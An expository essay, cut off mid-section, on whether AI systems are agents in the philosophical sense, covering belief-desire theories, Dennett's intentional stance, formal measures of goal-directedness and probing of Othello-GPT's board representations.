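# Can AI systems be treated as agents? Representation, reward and planning as tests of agency

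## What is an agent, and how is an AI model made?

An agent is a system that acts, rather than one in which things merely happen. Someone who walks down the stairs is acting, but someone who trips and falls down them is not, although both end up at the bottom. Philosophers commonly explain the difference by what goes on inside the person. On this view, an agent has goals, represents how things are, and uses those representations to achieve its goals.

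Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have features that look like each part of this description. Their internal workings carry information about the world, their developers often score them with a reward function during training, and some of them work out several steps in advance. Developers also call many of them "agents", but the word has a second, much looser meaning in computer science, so the label does not establish that these systems act in the philosophers' sense.

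### Two meanings of "agent"

Russell and Norvig (1995), in their leading textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, the parts that do the moving or switching. The definition doesn't mention beliefs or purposes, so a thermostat counts as an agent, with its thermometer as a sensor and its switch as an effector. Russell and Norvig also defined a rational agent as one whose actions make it as successful as possible, but someone, in practice the designer, has to decide how and when to measure success.

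Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, set this definition beside six others from computer science, and the seven differ even on whose purposes count. Franklin and Graesser (1997) say an autonomous agent pursues "its own agenda", while Wooldridge (1999) says agents are computer systems that act autonomously to meet "their design objectives". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own account does not require human-like mental states. Wooldridge and a colleague warned in 1995 that "agent" might turn into a "noise term", and Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, thinks the word is no longer of much use as it stands. She points to two papers about "agents" from the same AI conference. One describes a hierarchy of language models for making medical decisions, and the other describes systems trained to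 play hide and seek and look for treasure.

The loose sense of "agent" dates back to at least 1471, when a treatise on alchemy used the word for a force that can act on matter. This is the earliest known use in English, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*. Philosophers today usually use the word more narrowly, for a being that can act intentionally. Confusing the two senses can lead someone to attribute decisions to a thermostat. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a May 2026 symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, where the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that agency in the narrower sense includes pursuing ends of one's own, whereas an AI "agent" performs tasks that someone else assigns.

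### Action, belief and desire

The narrower sense comes mainly from G. E. M. Anscombe and Donald Davidson. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe proposed that intentional actions are those to which a certain question "Why?" applies. The New World Encyclopedia's *Action (philosophy)* explains that this question is a request for the person's reason. A man asked why he is filling the kettle can answer that he wants tea, but if he is asked why his knee jerked when the doctor tapped it, he can give only a cause, not a reason of his own.

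Reasons of this kind have two parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, Anscombe and the early Davidson both held that to act for a reason is to act in a way that a short piece of practical reasoning would justify. One premise gives the agent's goal, and the other gives the agent's view of how to reach it. Davidson matched the first with a desire and the second with a belief. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of List going to the kitchen because he wants to drink tea and believes there is tea there.

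Davidson added that the belief and the desire must cause the action. People often have several reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. Someone walking to the kitchen may want tea and also want to escape a dull guest in the living room, and either desire would make sense of the walk. Davidson thought that if tea was the real reason, it was because the desire for tea caused the walk.

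Behaviour caused by a fitting belief and desire is not always intentional. Suppose a man wants to ruin a colleague's papers and believes that spilling his tea would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand shakes and he spills the tea on them. His belief and desire gave him a reason to spill the tea and caused the spill, yet he did not spill it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and it remains the most serious problem for the causal theory. The problem also applies to machines, since an internal state may set off a fitting output without guiding it.

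On this account, an agent can do things it does not intend. If you turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is still your action, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light".

Fewer philosophers of action now hold the view in this form. Many follow Michael Bratman in treating intentions as distinct states that guide action and organise long-term plans, rather than as pairs of beliefs and desires. Others, including Anscombe, doubt that action can be explained in terms of simpler components, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most defenders of the causal theory are also realists about representation, meaning they hold that having beliefs and goals requires particular internal states that carry the right content and cause behaviour. Davidson thought that only creatures with language could have such attitudes,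 which rules out dogs but leaves it unclear whether language models could have them.

### Three conditions and a robot

A test that one can apply to machines needs wording that does not presuppose a human mind. Christian List and Philip Pettit supplied one in *Group Agency* (2011), a book about whether corporations, courts and other organised groups are agents in their own right. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, quotes their three conditions:

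- An agent has representational states "that depict how things are in the environment".
- It has motivational states, which lay down how the environment is to be if the agent is to be satisfied.
- It can process these states together, so that it steps in suitably when the environment does not match what a motivational state specifies.

When a representational state such as a belief doesn't match the world, the state should change, whereas a motivational state such as a desire calls for changing the world to match it. If someone believes there is tea in the kitchen and the cupboard is empty, the belief is mistaken and they should drop it. If they also want tea, the empty cupboard doesn't make that desire mistaken, and they should buy some.

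The book's motivating example of an agent is a robot, and *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) describes how such a robot would work. Its one goal is to keep the glasses, cups and bottles on a table upright. Receptors scan the table continually. When a bottle falls over, the receptors change, and the robot enters a state that it would not be in if the bottle were standing. That state represents the bottle, and the robot starts moving because the state does not match the goal. Where it rolls depends on the bottle's distance and direction, and how it grips depends on the bottle's size and shape. The receptors keep updating the representation while the robot grasps and lifts. If all goes well, the bottle ends up standing and the mismatch disappears.

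The robot can fail in belief, for example by registering the wrong position for an object under certain lighting. It can also fail in action, by knocking a bottle off the edge of the table even though it registered everything correctly.

Pettit also asks for flexibility. A sunflower reliably turns toward the sun, but he finds it implausible to call the plant an agent, because it copes with little more than changes in the sun's angle. A thermostat seems closer to the sunflower than to the robot. It has a temperature reading, a setting, and a switch that closes when the reading drops below the setting, so it satisfies all three conditions if they are read literally. But it responds to only one kind of change, and in only one way. Anyone who thinks the conditions are sufficient must either accept that the thermostat is an agent, though a very poor one, or say how much flexibility is enough.

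The thermostat has a distinct part that sets its goal, which Pettit's robot may lack. The robot has receptors whose state changes, but Pettit describes no separate record in it that bottles should be upright. Its goal may consist only in how the designers connected the parts.

### From neural network to language-model agent

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that many simple units carry out in layers. Each unit takes numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a fixed offset $b$, and applies a simple function $f$, for instance one that turns negative totals into zero:

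$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The weights $w$ stay the same from one input to the next and store whatever the network has acquired in training. The outputs $a$ are the network's activations, which exist only while it processes a particular input. A large model has billions of weights, and nobody writes them by hand.

An image classifier that sorts photographs of animals takes in the brightness and colour of each point in a picture as numbers and produces a score for each possible label. Its weights are random at first, so the scores are useless. For each batch of training photographs, a program compares the scores with the correct labels and calculates an error. It then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights a little accordingly. After many rounds, the network labels most photographs correctly,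 including ones that were not in the training set. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) observes that people do not usually call such systems agents, because they only predict and categorise.

The classifier's answer has no influence on which photograph comes next. In reinforcement learning the system's output does affect its later input. At each step the system is in some state, such as a position on a Go board. It takes an action, here a move, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The rule that leads from state to action is the policy, nowadays usually a neural network. The reward function is the rule that fixes the numbers, and for Go it can be as simple as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. Training adjusts the weights of the policy, $\pi$, so as to raise the total reward that it collects on average over a whole game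 of $T$ moves:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T\right]$$

A move that gains nothing immediately can still be worth making. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, developed its policies by playing large numbers of games against itself and keeping track of wins and losses. AlphaZero later learned chess and Go without human games to copy, and Chai and Railton report that it came up with entirely new moves.

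A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the one that came next. Because the text already contains the correct answers, developers can train on enormous amounts of it without labelling any. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again.

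After this training, a model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it further with reward. In one method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its scores serve as the reward. In another, a program checks whether the solution to a math problem is correct or whether code runs. In the terms of reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the language model is the policy.

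To turn a language model into a language-model agent, developers run it in a loop with tools, memory and a task. Chai and Railton describe an agent asked to buy a cinema ticket for a particular evening. A surrounding program might give the model the request, a record of earlier conversations and a list of tools, such as a web search and a payment form. The model generates text that names a tool and what to enter into it. If the tool is the web search, the program runs the search, adds the results, such as film times and reviews, to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop repeats until the ticket is bought or something stops it. The model's weights usually stay fixed throughout, so anything the system learns along the way has to be stored in the accumulated text or elsewhere. Bent requires an agent to have a lasting effect on its environment, pursue objectives over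 several steps, and keep a record of the environment's state between interactions. She would not count a basic chatbot as an agent, but the ticket buyer arguably meets all three requirements.

### Where the match is doubtful

The philosophical conditions for agency seem to match parts of an AI system. Learned representations would be the representational states, the reward function would supply the motivation, and planning would be the capacity to act on both.

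| System | Possible representation | Possible motivation | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The temperature reading | The temperature setting | Switches the heating on or off |
| Image classifier | Activations that differ between cats and dogs | None obvious, only an error score in training | Outputs a label |
| Go-playing system | Activations that vary with the position on the board | Reward for winning, in training | Makes a move, often after a search through possible continuations |
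| Language-model agent | Activations, and the text it has accumulated | Reward in later training, and the user's request | Generates text that sets tools in motion |

The reward function usually lies outside the trained model. For a Go-playing network, it is a few lines in the training program. After training, the developers could delete those lines or rewrite them to reward losing, and the network would play as well as before unless training resumed. By contrast, turning a thermostat's setting down far enough switches the heating off. Reward shaped the Go-playing policy, but it is a further question whether the trained network contains any state that specifies winning.

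Dai looks for a language model's motivational state in the user's prompt and in the fine-tuning that follows initial training. Both affect the system when it produces its output. But a prompt is also input. A request for a cinema ticket, for example, carries the information that somebody wants one, and whether the request works as a goal of the system depends on what the network does with that information.

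A separate objection is that an AI system's goals come from other people. Clémence Bergerot, a researcher on reinforcement learning, raised it at the symposium Facal wrote up, and it fairly describes how engineers set these systems up. But it doesn't settle whether the system itself has those goals, since a taxi driver gets the destination from the passenger and still has the goal of reaching it.

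Representations raise a different difficulty because a system can contain information that it doesn't use. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree does nothing with it. Likewise, an image classifier's activations might differ between indoor and outdoor scenes even if none of its labels depends on the difference. Pettit's robot meets a higher standard because its changed state affects what it does next. The activations that separate cats from dogs do affect the classifier's output, but that output is only a label, and whoever reads it decides what to do with it. If the same classifier, with its weights unchanged, controlled a cat flap that opened for cats and stayed shut for dogs, the combined device would begin to resemble a thermostat.

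Of the three tests, planning fits List and Pettit's conditions for agency least well, because the conditions do not require it. Their robot could set a bottle upright through a series of well-adjusted reactions, without comparing possible futures. A system can also produce a plan without having the goal that the plan serves. A language model can write a week's itinerary for Lisbon because it was trained on many itineraries, and nobody supposes that it is trying to get to Lisbon. In a language-model agent, the written plan goes back into the input. It may steer the later steps, or the system may do something else.

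These doubts all concern what goes on inside a system. They matter much less to anyone who agrees with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it will do.

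## Is a system an agent if treating it as one predicts what it does?

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do, which he called stances, and a chess computer can illustrate all three. Taking the physical stance means predicting the computer's moves from the voltages in its circuits and the laws of physics. In principle this would predict every move, but the calculation would take too long. Taking the design stance means assuming that the computer does what its makers built it to do, so someone who knows nothing about circuits can still predict that pressing "new game" will set up the pieces. Taking the intentional stance means treating the computer as a rational agent that knows the position and wants to win, and asking what such an agent would do. If only one move saves the queen, for example, the computer will probably play it.

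Dennett thought that a system is an agent if the intentional stance successfully predicts what it does, because there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways best explained by ascribing them.

Dennett's case starts with people. We decide that a neighbour wants coffee without examining her brain, and if we did examine it, we would find no single cell that wants anything. Dennett imagined Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Earth. They could predict that a car will stop outside a certain house at six and that the driver will get out holding a bottle of wine. A person who overheard the driver's wife phone him to ask for wine could predict the same thing from that call alone. Dennett concluded that this person has noticed a real pattern, which the Martians would miss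 if they thought only about particles.

Dennett required a system to be "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. This addresses the worry that a predictive test would count everything as an agent. Treating a lectern as wanting to stay exactly where it is, for example, correctly predicts that it will. But Dennett argued that ascribing this desire adds nothing, since we could already predict that the lectern would stay put.

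### Evidence of agency, or agency itself?

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, objects that Dennett's definition makes agency depend too much on the observer. List keeps the test but treats passing it as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. A driving licence is good evidence that its holder can drive, but it isn't the ability to drive. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because assuming it explains so much, but they don't think gravity consists in the success of their explanations.

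Dennett and List will agree about most systems, but they may disagree about a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. It holds conversations by looking up each reply in a vast stored table of sensible conversations. From the outside, it is as predictable as a person. If predictability is all there is to having beliefs, the machine has them. On List's version, we could instead say that its predictability was good but misleading evidence, as we learned by looking inside. Dennett replied that the table would be far too large for anyone to build. That makes the case less urgent, but it doesn't settle what we should think if someone did build it.

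List also requires that viewing a system as an agent be clearly superior to not doing so, which is a stricter test than whether that view predicts what the system does. He thinks a chess computer fails because we can equally well describe it as a system that moves from one board position to the next by a fixed rule. He concedes in a footnote that stating the rule may require mentioning the function the program maximises, in which case the description still in effect includes the goal. A thermostat fails for the same reason as the chess computer. People pass, since we have no hope of explaining why they vote or turn up for work without mentioning what they want. An AI system would pass if it were so complex that non-intentional explanations became practically infeasible.

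That last condition fits poorly with realism, because what is practically infeasible depends on who is explaining. The failure of other explanations is also little evidence of agency unless the intentional one succeeds. Weather, for example, is too complex for anyone to calculate exactly, but nobody infers that storms have goals. List does not say how well the intentional explanation has to succeed.

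### A chatbot's wants

It is easy to say what a chess computer wants, if it wants anything, but much less clear which goal to attribute to a chatbot to predict what it will do. List notes that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or differently worded prompts, as one would expect if no stable belief lay behind them. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, asked separately whether language models have internal representations and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They argued that the models meet the main philosophical conditions for representation, but found the evidence on action inconclusive.

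Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask how a name made up by a language model can refer to something nobody has named before. Perhaps everything else a model generates gets its meaning from human authors, as a printed book does, but a new name has no earlier use to get its meaning from. The puzzle disappears if the model intended the name to refer to that thing. An interpretationist can say it did, as long as ascribing the intention explains the output well. Lederman and Mahowald stress that very simple creatures could have intentions in this sense, and that having them would not require consciousness or intelligence.

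Language-model agents are a better case for the interpretationist, because their behavior extends over time. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a simulated world in which each character was a language-model agent with a written description. One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Over the day, that character had many conversations, and the party gradually took shape. *AI Wellbeing* argues that without the goal, little unifies the conversations or explains the result.

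A critic could answer that the model was only continuing the text in a way that fit the description. This may be true, but that explanation alone doesn't predict what the model will write, because to work out which continuation fits, we have to ask what someone planning a party would do. A more serious difficulty is that we also use the intentional stance to predict what characters in novels will do, and they have no beliefs or desires. So even if the prediction succeeds, it may be unclear whether the model has the goal or only the character does.

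### A robot and its charger

To ask whether a goal predicts behaviour well, one needs something to compare it with. Suppose a robot comes to ten forks in a corridor and at nine of them turns towards its charger. One hypothesis is that it has the goal of reaching the charger and is fairly competent, so that it turns the right way with probability 0.9 each time. The rival hypothesis is that it turns at random. The probability of the observed turns under the goal hypothesis, divided by their probability under the coin-flip hypothesis, is

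$$\frac{0.9^9 \times 0.1}{0.5^{10}} \approx \frac{0.0387}{0.00098} \approx 40$$

Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 97.5% confident in the goal. Ten forks can justify that much confidence because the alternative, a coin flip, predicts the turns poorly. If the charger stands under a lamp, "turns towards the light" fits the same ten turns equally well. That might describe another goal, or just two light sensors wired to two wheels, with no goal at all.

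Moving the charger into the dark will distinguish the charger hypothesis from the lamp hypothesis, which more forks of the same kind never will. If one branch now leads to the charger and the other to the lamp, a single turn towards the charger favours the charger hypothesis by 9 to 1, and three in a row favour it by 729 to 1.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of comparison into a general test. They call a system a device when we describe it directly by a rule that leads from what it has received so far to its next output. They call it an agent when we describe it by a goal, in the form of a function that scores outcomes, and derive its outputs by working out which actions would best achieve that goal. To allow for mistakes, the agent may take a wrong action some fraction of the time. Let $M_g$ be the probability of the observed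 behaviour averaged over all the goals under consideration, and $M_d$ its probability averaged over all the device rules. If the observer starts out undecided, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle they steered around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They compared hypotheses in which the triangle was an agent that wanted to reach one of the balloons with hypotheses in which it was a device that could respond only to its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. The odds below follow from the probabilities they reported.

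| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Nearly 300 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

An inefficient route can still be strong evidence of a goal. Neither the agent nor the device hypotheses predicted the random moves well, so the verdict of "device" means only that the device hypotheses predicted them slightly better.

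In another run, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon, then turned back and went to the green one. When the researchers assumed that agents stick to a single goal, the odds favored the device description by about a trillion to one. When they allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the odds favored the agent description by hundreds of trillions to one. The triangle's movement was the same in both comparisons, so the reliability of the odds depended on which hypotheses the researchers had included.

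Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how strongly the observer favors simple descriptions. "It wants to win at Go" is a very short description of AlphaGo's policy network, and a list of its weights is a very long one, so the intentional stance suits the network even when it reacts to each position without any search. A thermostat is a borderline case because "keep the room near the set temperature" and "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" are about equally simple. But if the observer has unlimited computing time, any agent can be redescribed as a device with a limited increase in length, because a device rule may itself contain a program that works out what an agent would do. If the observer penalizes device descriptions for computing time, everything may start to look like an agent unless agent descriptions get a similar penalty. Orseau and colleagues accept that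 their probability that a system is an agent is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge and limitations.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

A yes-or-no comparison doesn't show differences of degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score instead, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The paper defines a system as goal-directed towards something to the extent that we can predict its decisions well by supposing that it is optimising for that thing.

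Computing the score takes three steps. First, one writes the supposed goal as a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each outcome. Then, for every level of success that is attainable, one finds the policy that reaches exactly this level while being as random as possible in all other respects. This avoids assuming that only highly competent systems have goals. Finally, one picks whichever of these policies, $\pi'$, best predicts the actual policy $\pi$, and measures how much better it does than blind guessing:

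$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid o_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ runs over the system's decisions, $o_D$ is what it observes before each one, and $n_D$ is the number of options it has. A mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19, because the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing. A mouse that always goes for the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. The robot scores 0.37 per fork, or 3.7 over ten forks, which is the natural logarithm of 40, so MEG measures the same evidence against a coin flip on a logarithmic scale.

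A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score reflects whether its behaviour towards the cheese is accidental, whichever way it runs. In a grid where an optimal policy had to reach a single goal square, the score was 37.8. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal to four squares, the policy was again optimal, but the score fell to 18.9. More policies do well on an easy task, so doing well on it is weaker evidence of trying to reach the goal. The score should therefore not be read as the strength of a desire.

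MEG also has no competing hypothesis like Orseau and colleagues' device, so a reflex that reliably produces some outcome can score as well as a plan to produce it. The score also depends on which outcomes one measures. With a flexible enough choice of utility function, every policy without randomness is maximally directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say it would not be very insightful to score a language model by the text it outputs. For a chatbot, one would need to measure some effect of the text, such as what the user does next, and someone has to work out which effect is the right one.

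### What if the actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents* (2023), Kenton and colleagues suggested a causal test for agency, based on whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn because water makes the grass green. He would presumably water it less if someone replaced the grass with a kind that needs less water, whereas a sprinkler on a timer would carry on as before.

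For the robot, one could cut the charger's power but leave it under its lit lamp. A robot that only follows light will keep coming, while one that goes there for electricity should stop after it has had a chance to find out that there is none. This experiment can distinguish a goal from a reflex, which observing more forks could not do.

The condition that the system has a chance to find out makes the test hard to apply to trained networks. A trained Go network would keep playing as before if someone rewrote its reward function, or if the rules of the game changed and nothing in its input indicated this. Only further training would change its policy, so whether it passes the test depends on whether retraining counts as the system adapting or as somebody replacing one policy with another. MacDermott and colleagues accept adaptation over very different timescales, from a person putting on a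 coat to a species evolving warmer fur. A language-model agent can adapt faster than a network that needs retraining, because one can tell it in the prompt that a tool now works differently.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues object that the causal test requires someone to label some variables as mechanisms, meaning variables that fix how others respond. A diagram of the mouse contains an agent when it has these labels but not when they are removed, even if the diagram is otherwise essentially identical. But they also concede the causal test's main advantage over MEG, which measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the circumstances observed. A false goal may predict that behaviour perfectly well, as in the lamp example.

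### How far observed behaviour can take us

Someone deploying an AI system usually wants to know what it will do in untested circumstances. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can infer about this from past behaviour, under assumptions that favour the intentional stance. They assumed that the system acts as if it has a world model and chooses whatever is best according to that model, that the observer knows what the system is trying to maximise, and that the system's beliefs about the effects of its actions are exactly right in the environment where the observer watched it.

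Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between treatments A and B. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which is at a certain level in 40% of patients. A hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that the system might have, and the success rates below follow from their equations.

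| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either world model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first world model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second world model | 80% | 40% |

The two models match on everything the observer could have recorded among the original patients, including how often each outcome occurs at each level of blood pressure. Yet a system with the first model will give the new patients treatment B, and a system with the second will give them A, so more observation of the original patients would not help the observer predict which treatment a system will give.

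There is a formula for what the observer can rule out. In this simple case, the advantage that the system sees in treatment B over treatment A for the new patients is at least

$$P_B(z, \text{success}) + P_A(z, \text{failure}) - 1$$

where $z$ is the fixed level of blood pressure and each $P$ is a proportion of the original patients under one treatment. If the result is positive, the observer can be sure that the system won't choose A. Here it is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. It could not have been positive in any case, because only 40% of patients had that blood pressure, so the two proportions could add up to at most 0.8. Behaviour is a good guide to new situations that resemble common old ones, and a poor guide to the rest.

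Watching the system in several environments narrows the range, as does knowing something about which variables affect which. Past behaviour rules out nothing if we know only that something about some variable will change, but not how. It also rules out nothing if the system has internalised a different goal from the one its developers measure and nobody knows how the two are related. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can never show whether a system believes its own decisions are fair, if fairness is defined by what would have happened had the person belonged to another group.

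These theorems limit what an observer can learn from a finite stretch of behaviour. They don't refute Dennett, because the pattern he has in mind includes what a system would do in other circumstances as well as what someone has seen it do. If the medical system were given a patient on the second drug, its choice would count against one of the two models. But the theorems do weaken any argument that a system will keep behaving as if it had a certain goal because it has done so until now, and the intentional stance is useful mostly because it supports that kind of argument.

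### Cheese, and what counts as wanting it

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Suppose the maze contains no cheese. Nothing the mouse does can then change its chance of getting any, so wandering at random does as well as any other policy, and MEG gives every policy a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the measure confuses having a goal with being able to reach it. They are right that a score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues say this themselves, since they offer the score as a measure of evidence, and a maze without cheese provides none.

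Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might or might not want cream cheese, or cheese it could eat only tomorrow. Each added condition gives a slightly different goal. Experiments can settle many of these questions, for example by putting cream cheese in the maze. They can't settle all of them, but human desires are no more precise. Someone who wants tea may have no settled view about whether lukewarm tea would do, and we don't conclude that the desire is only an observer's interpretation.

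Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse to the maze. If each mouse adjusts to what it expects of the other, a move away from the cheese might be a bluff or the result of a poor sense of smell. Predicting what a mouse with a given goal will do then requires modelling its model of the other mouse, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. A realist can accept this, since the calculation may be hard for us even if the mice have definite goals. The difficulty matters more to an interpretationist, who needs the ascription to be useful. Even so, chess players predict their opponents' moves by ascribing goals to them, without having to solve the game.

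One alternative is to look for goals inside the system. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start with a behavioural definition, on which a policy is goal-directed if optimising for a randomly chosen reward function is much more likely to produce it than choosing a policy at random. For language models, they trained a classifier on activations to distinguish models fine-tuned on scattered words of a text from models fine-tuned on every word. The classifier also worked on a different set of maths problems from the one it was trained on. Rajcic and Søgaard reply with an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Classifiers given the raw weights could not tell which task a network had learned. Neither result is strong evidence either way, because fine-tuning on scattered words is a distant proxy for having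 a goal, and failing to read a task from the weights of tiny networks doesn't show that larger ones lack goals that can be read from their activations.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows how a system fits a modelling framework rather than a property of the system itself. They accept that such measurements can be useful when researchers state their assumptions and choose suitable settings.

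### Does relativity to a frame make agency unreal?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) give the most general version of this challenge in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They adopt an existing account on which an agent has four properties: it is an individual, it is the source of its own actions, it has goals, and it adapts what it does to pursue them. They argue that whether a system has each property depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

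Treating something as an individual requires drawing a boundary around it. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it. For a program that learns through a neural network, one could draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers, and the choice changes quantities such as the program's best policy. The choice of boundary seems the least worrying of the four choices, because a question about the person is different from a question about the person with the stick, and we should expect the answers to differ. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone.

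The causal test is supposed to capture differences like the one between a bird that moves itself by flapping its wings and a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. But its answer depends on which variables one includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. In the sprinkler example, a Mr Jones with a broken sprinkler has no agency in a diagram that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, even though he can still walk around his garden.

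One can describe any system as if it had goals. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Similarly, a reward function that gives zero to every outcome makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with anything a system could do. To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, for instance that a goal must help predict what the system does. The zero reward function fails this test because it predicts actions no better than random guessing, so its MEG score is always 0.

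Similarly, whether a system adapts depends on which changes an observer chooses to count. A fixed policy responds differently to different inputs, which could count as adaptation, but its response to any given input never changes.

Abel and colleagues argue persuasively that these choices exist, but that doesn't make agency unreal. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train doing 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the track. Speed is always relative to a frame, but both speeds are real. The comparison is imperfect because physics has exact rules for converting between frames, while Abel and colleagues have not yet even defined a frame for agency mathematically.

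They also go too far in calling the choice of frame arbitrary. They themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power could select among frames, and if it can, some frames are better than others. An observer who leaves the charger's position out of the description will find no goal in the robot and will be unable to predict turns that someone else predicts nine times out of ten. So far, this fits both Dennett's view and List's, since on either view the pattern is there whether or not anyone looks for it.

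Suppose two equally simple goals each fit everything a system does and everything it would do in any other surroundings. An interpretationist has to say that there is no fact about which of the two goals the system has. A realist can say that there is a fact, and that it depends on what the system's internal states represent.

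## Do trained models contain states that represent the world?

A realist who wants to know what a system believes has to look inside it for states that represent how things are. Claims about such states vary in strength. A thermostat's thermometer reading, for example, carries information about the room, and the thermostat uses this information to control the heating. The reading can also be wrong. If someone holds a candle under the thermometer, the heating stays off even though the room is cold. Even so, few people would say the thermostat believes that the room is warm.

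Researchers have to establish separately that a neural network's activations carry information about the world, that the network uses this information, and that the resulting state can be wrong. Activations might carry information that the network does not use, and even a state that meets all three conditions might be no more a belief than a thermometer reading is.

### Reading a board from activations

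Philosophers define carrying information in terms of probability. On Fred Dretske's strict version, a state carries the information that it is raining only if, given that state and suitable background conditions, the probability of rain is 1. Others require only that the state make rain more likely. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet this condition. Their main evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to predict a feature of the world from a network's activations. A probe has no access to the network's input, so if it predicts the feature correctly, the activations must carry information about it.

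Their central example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello and described in 2023. Players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then turn over. Li and colleagues trained the model only on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3 D3", without describing the rules or the board. It learned to give legal moves a high probability.

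To do this reliably, it helps to know which discs have changed colour, and the list of moves doesn't record that. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or blank from the model's activations. The probes misclassified only 1.7% of squares, or about one per board.

But the list of moves also carries complete information about the board, even in Dretske's strict sense, because only one position can result from a given list. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore consider the possibility that the activations merely record the moves, and that the probe learned the rules of Othello during its own training and uses them to compute the board. In that case, the low error rate would be evidence about the probe rather than the model.

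Probes also give very different results if researchers describe the game in terms of "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, as Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. "Mine" and "yours" suit the model's task better because they make the rule for a legal move the same on every turn. A probe can only test for categories that its designer thought of, and the network may use others.

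### Editing the board

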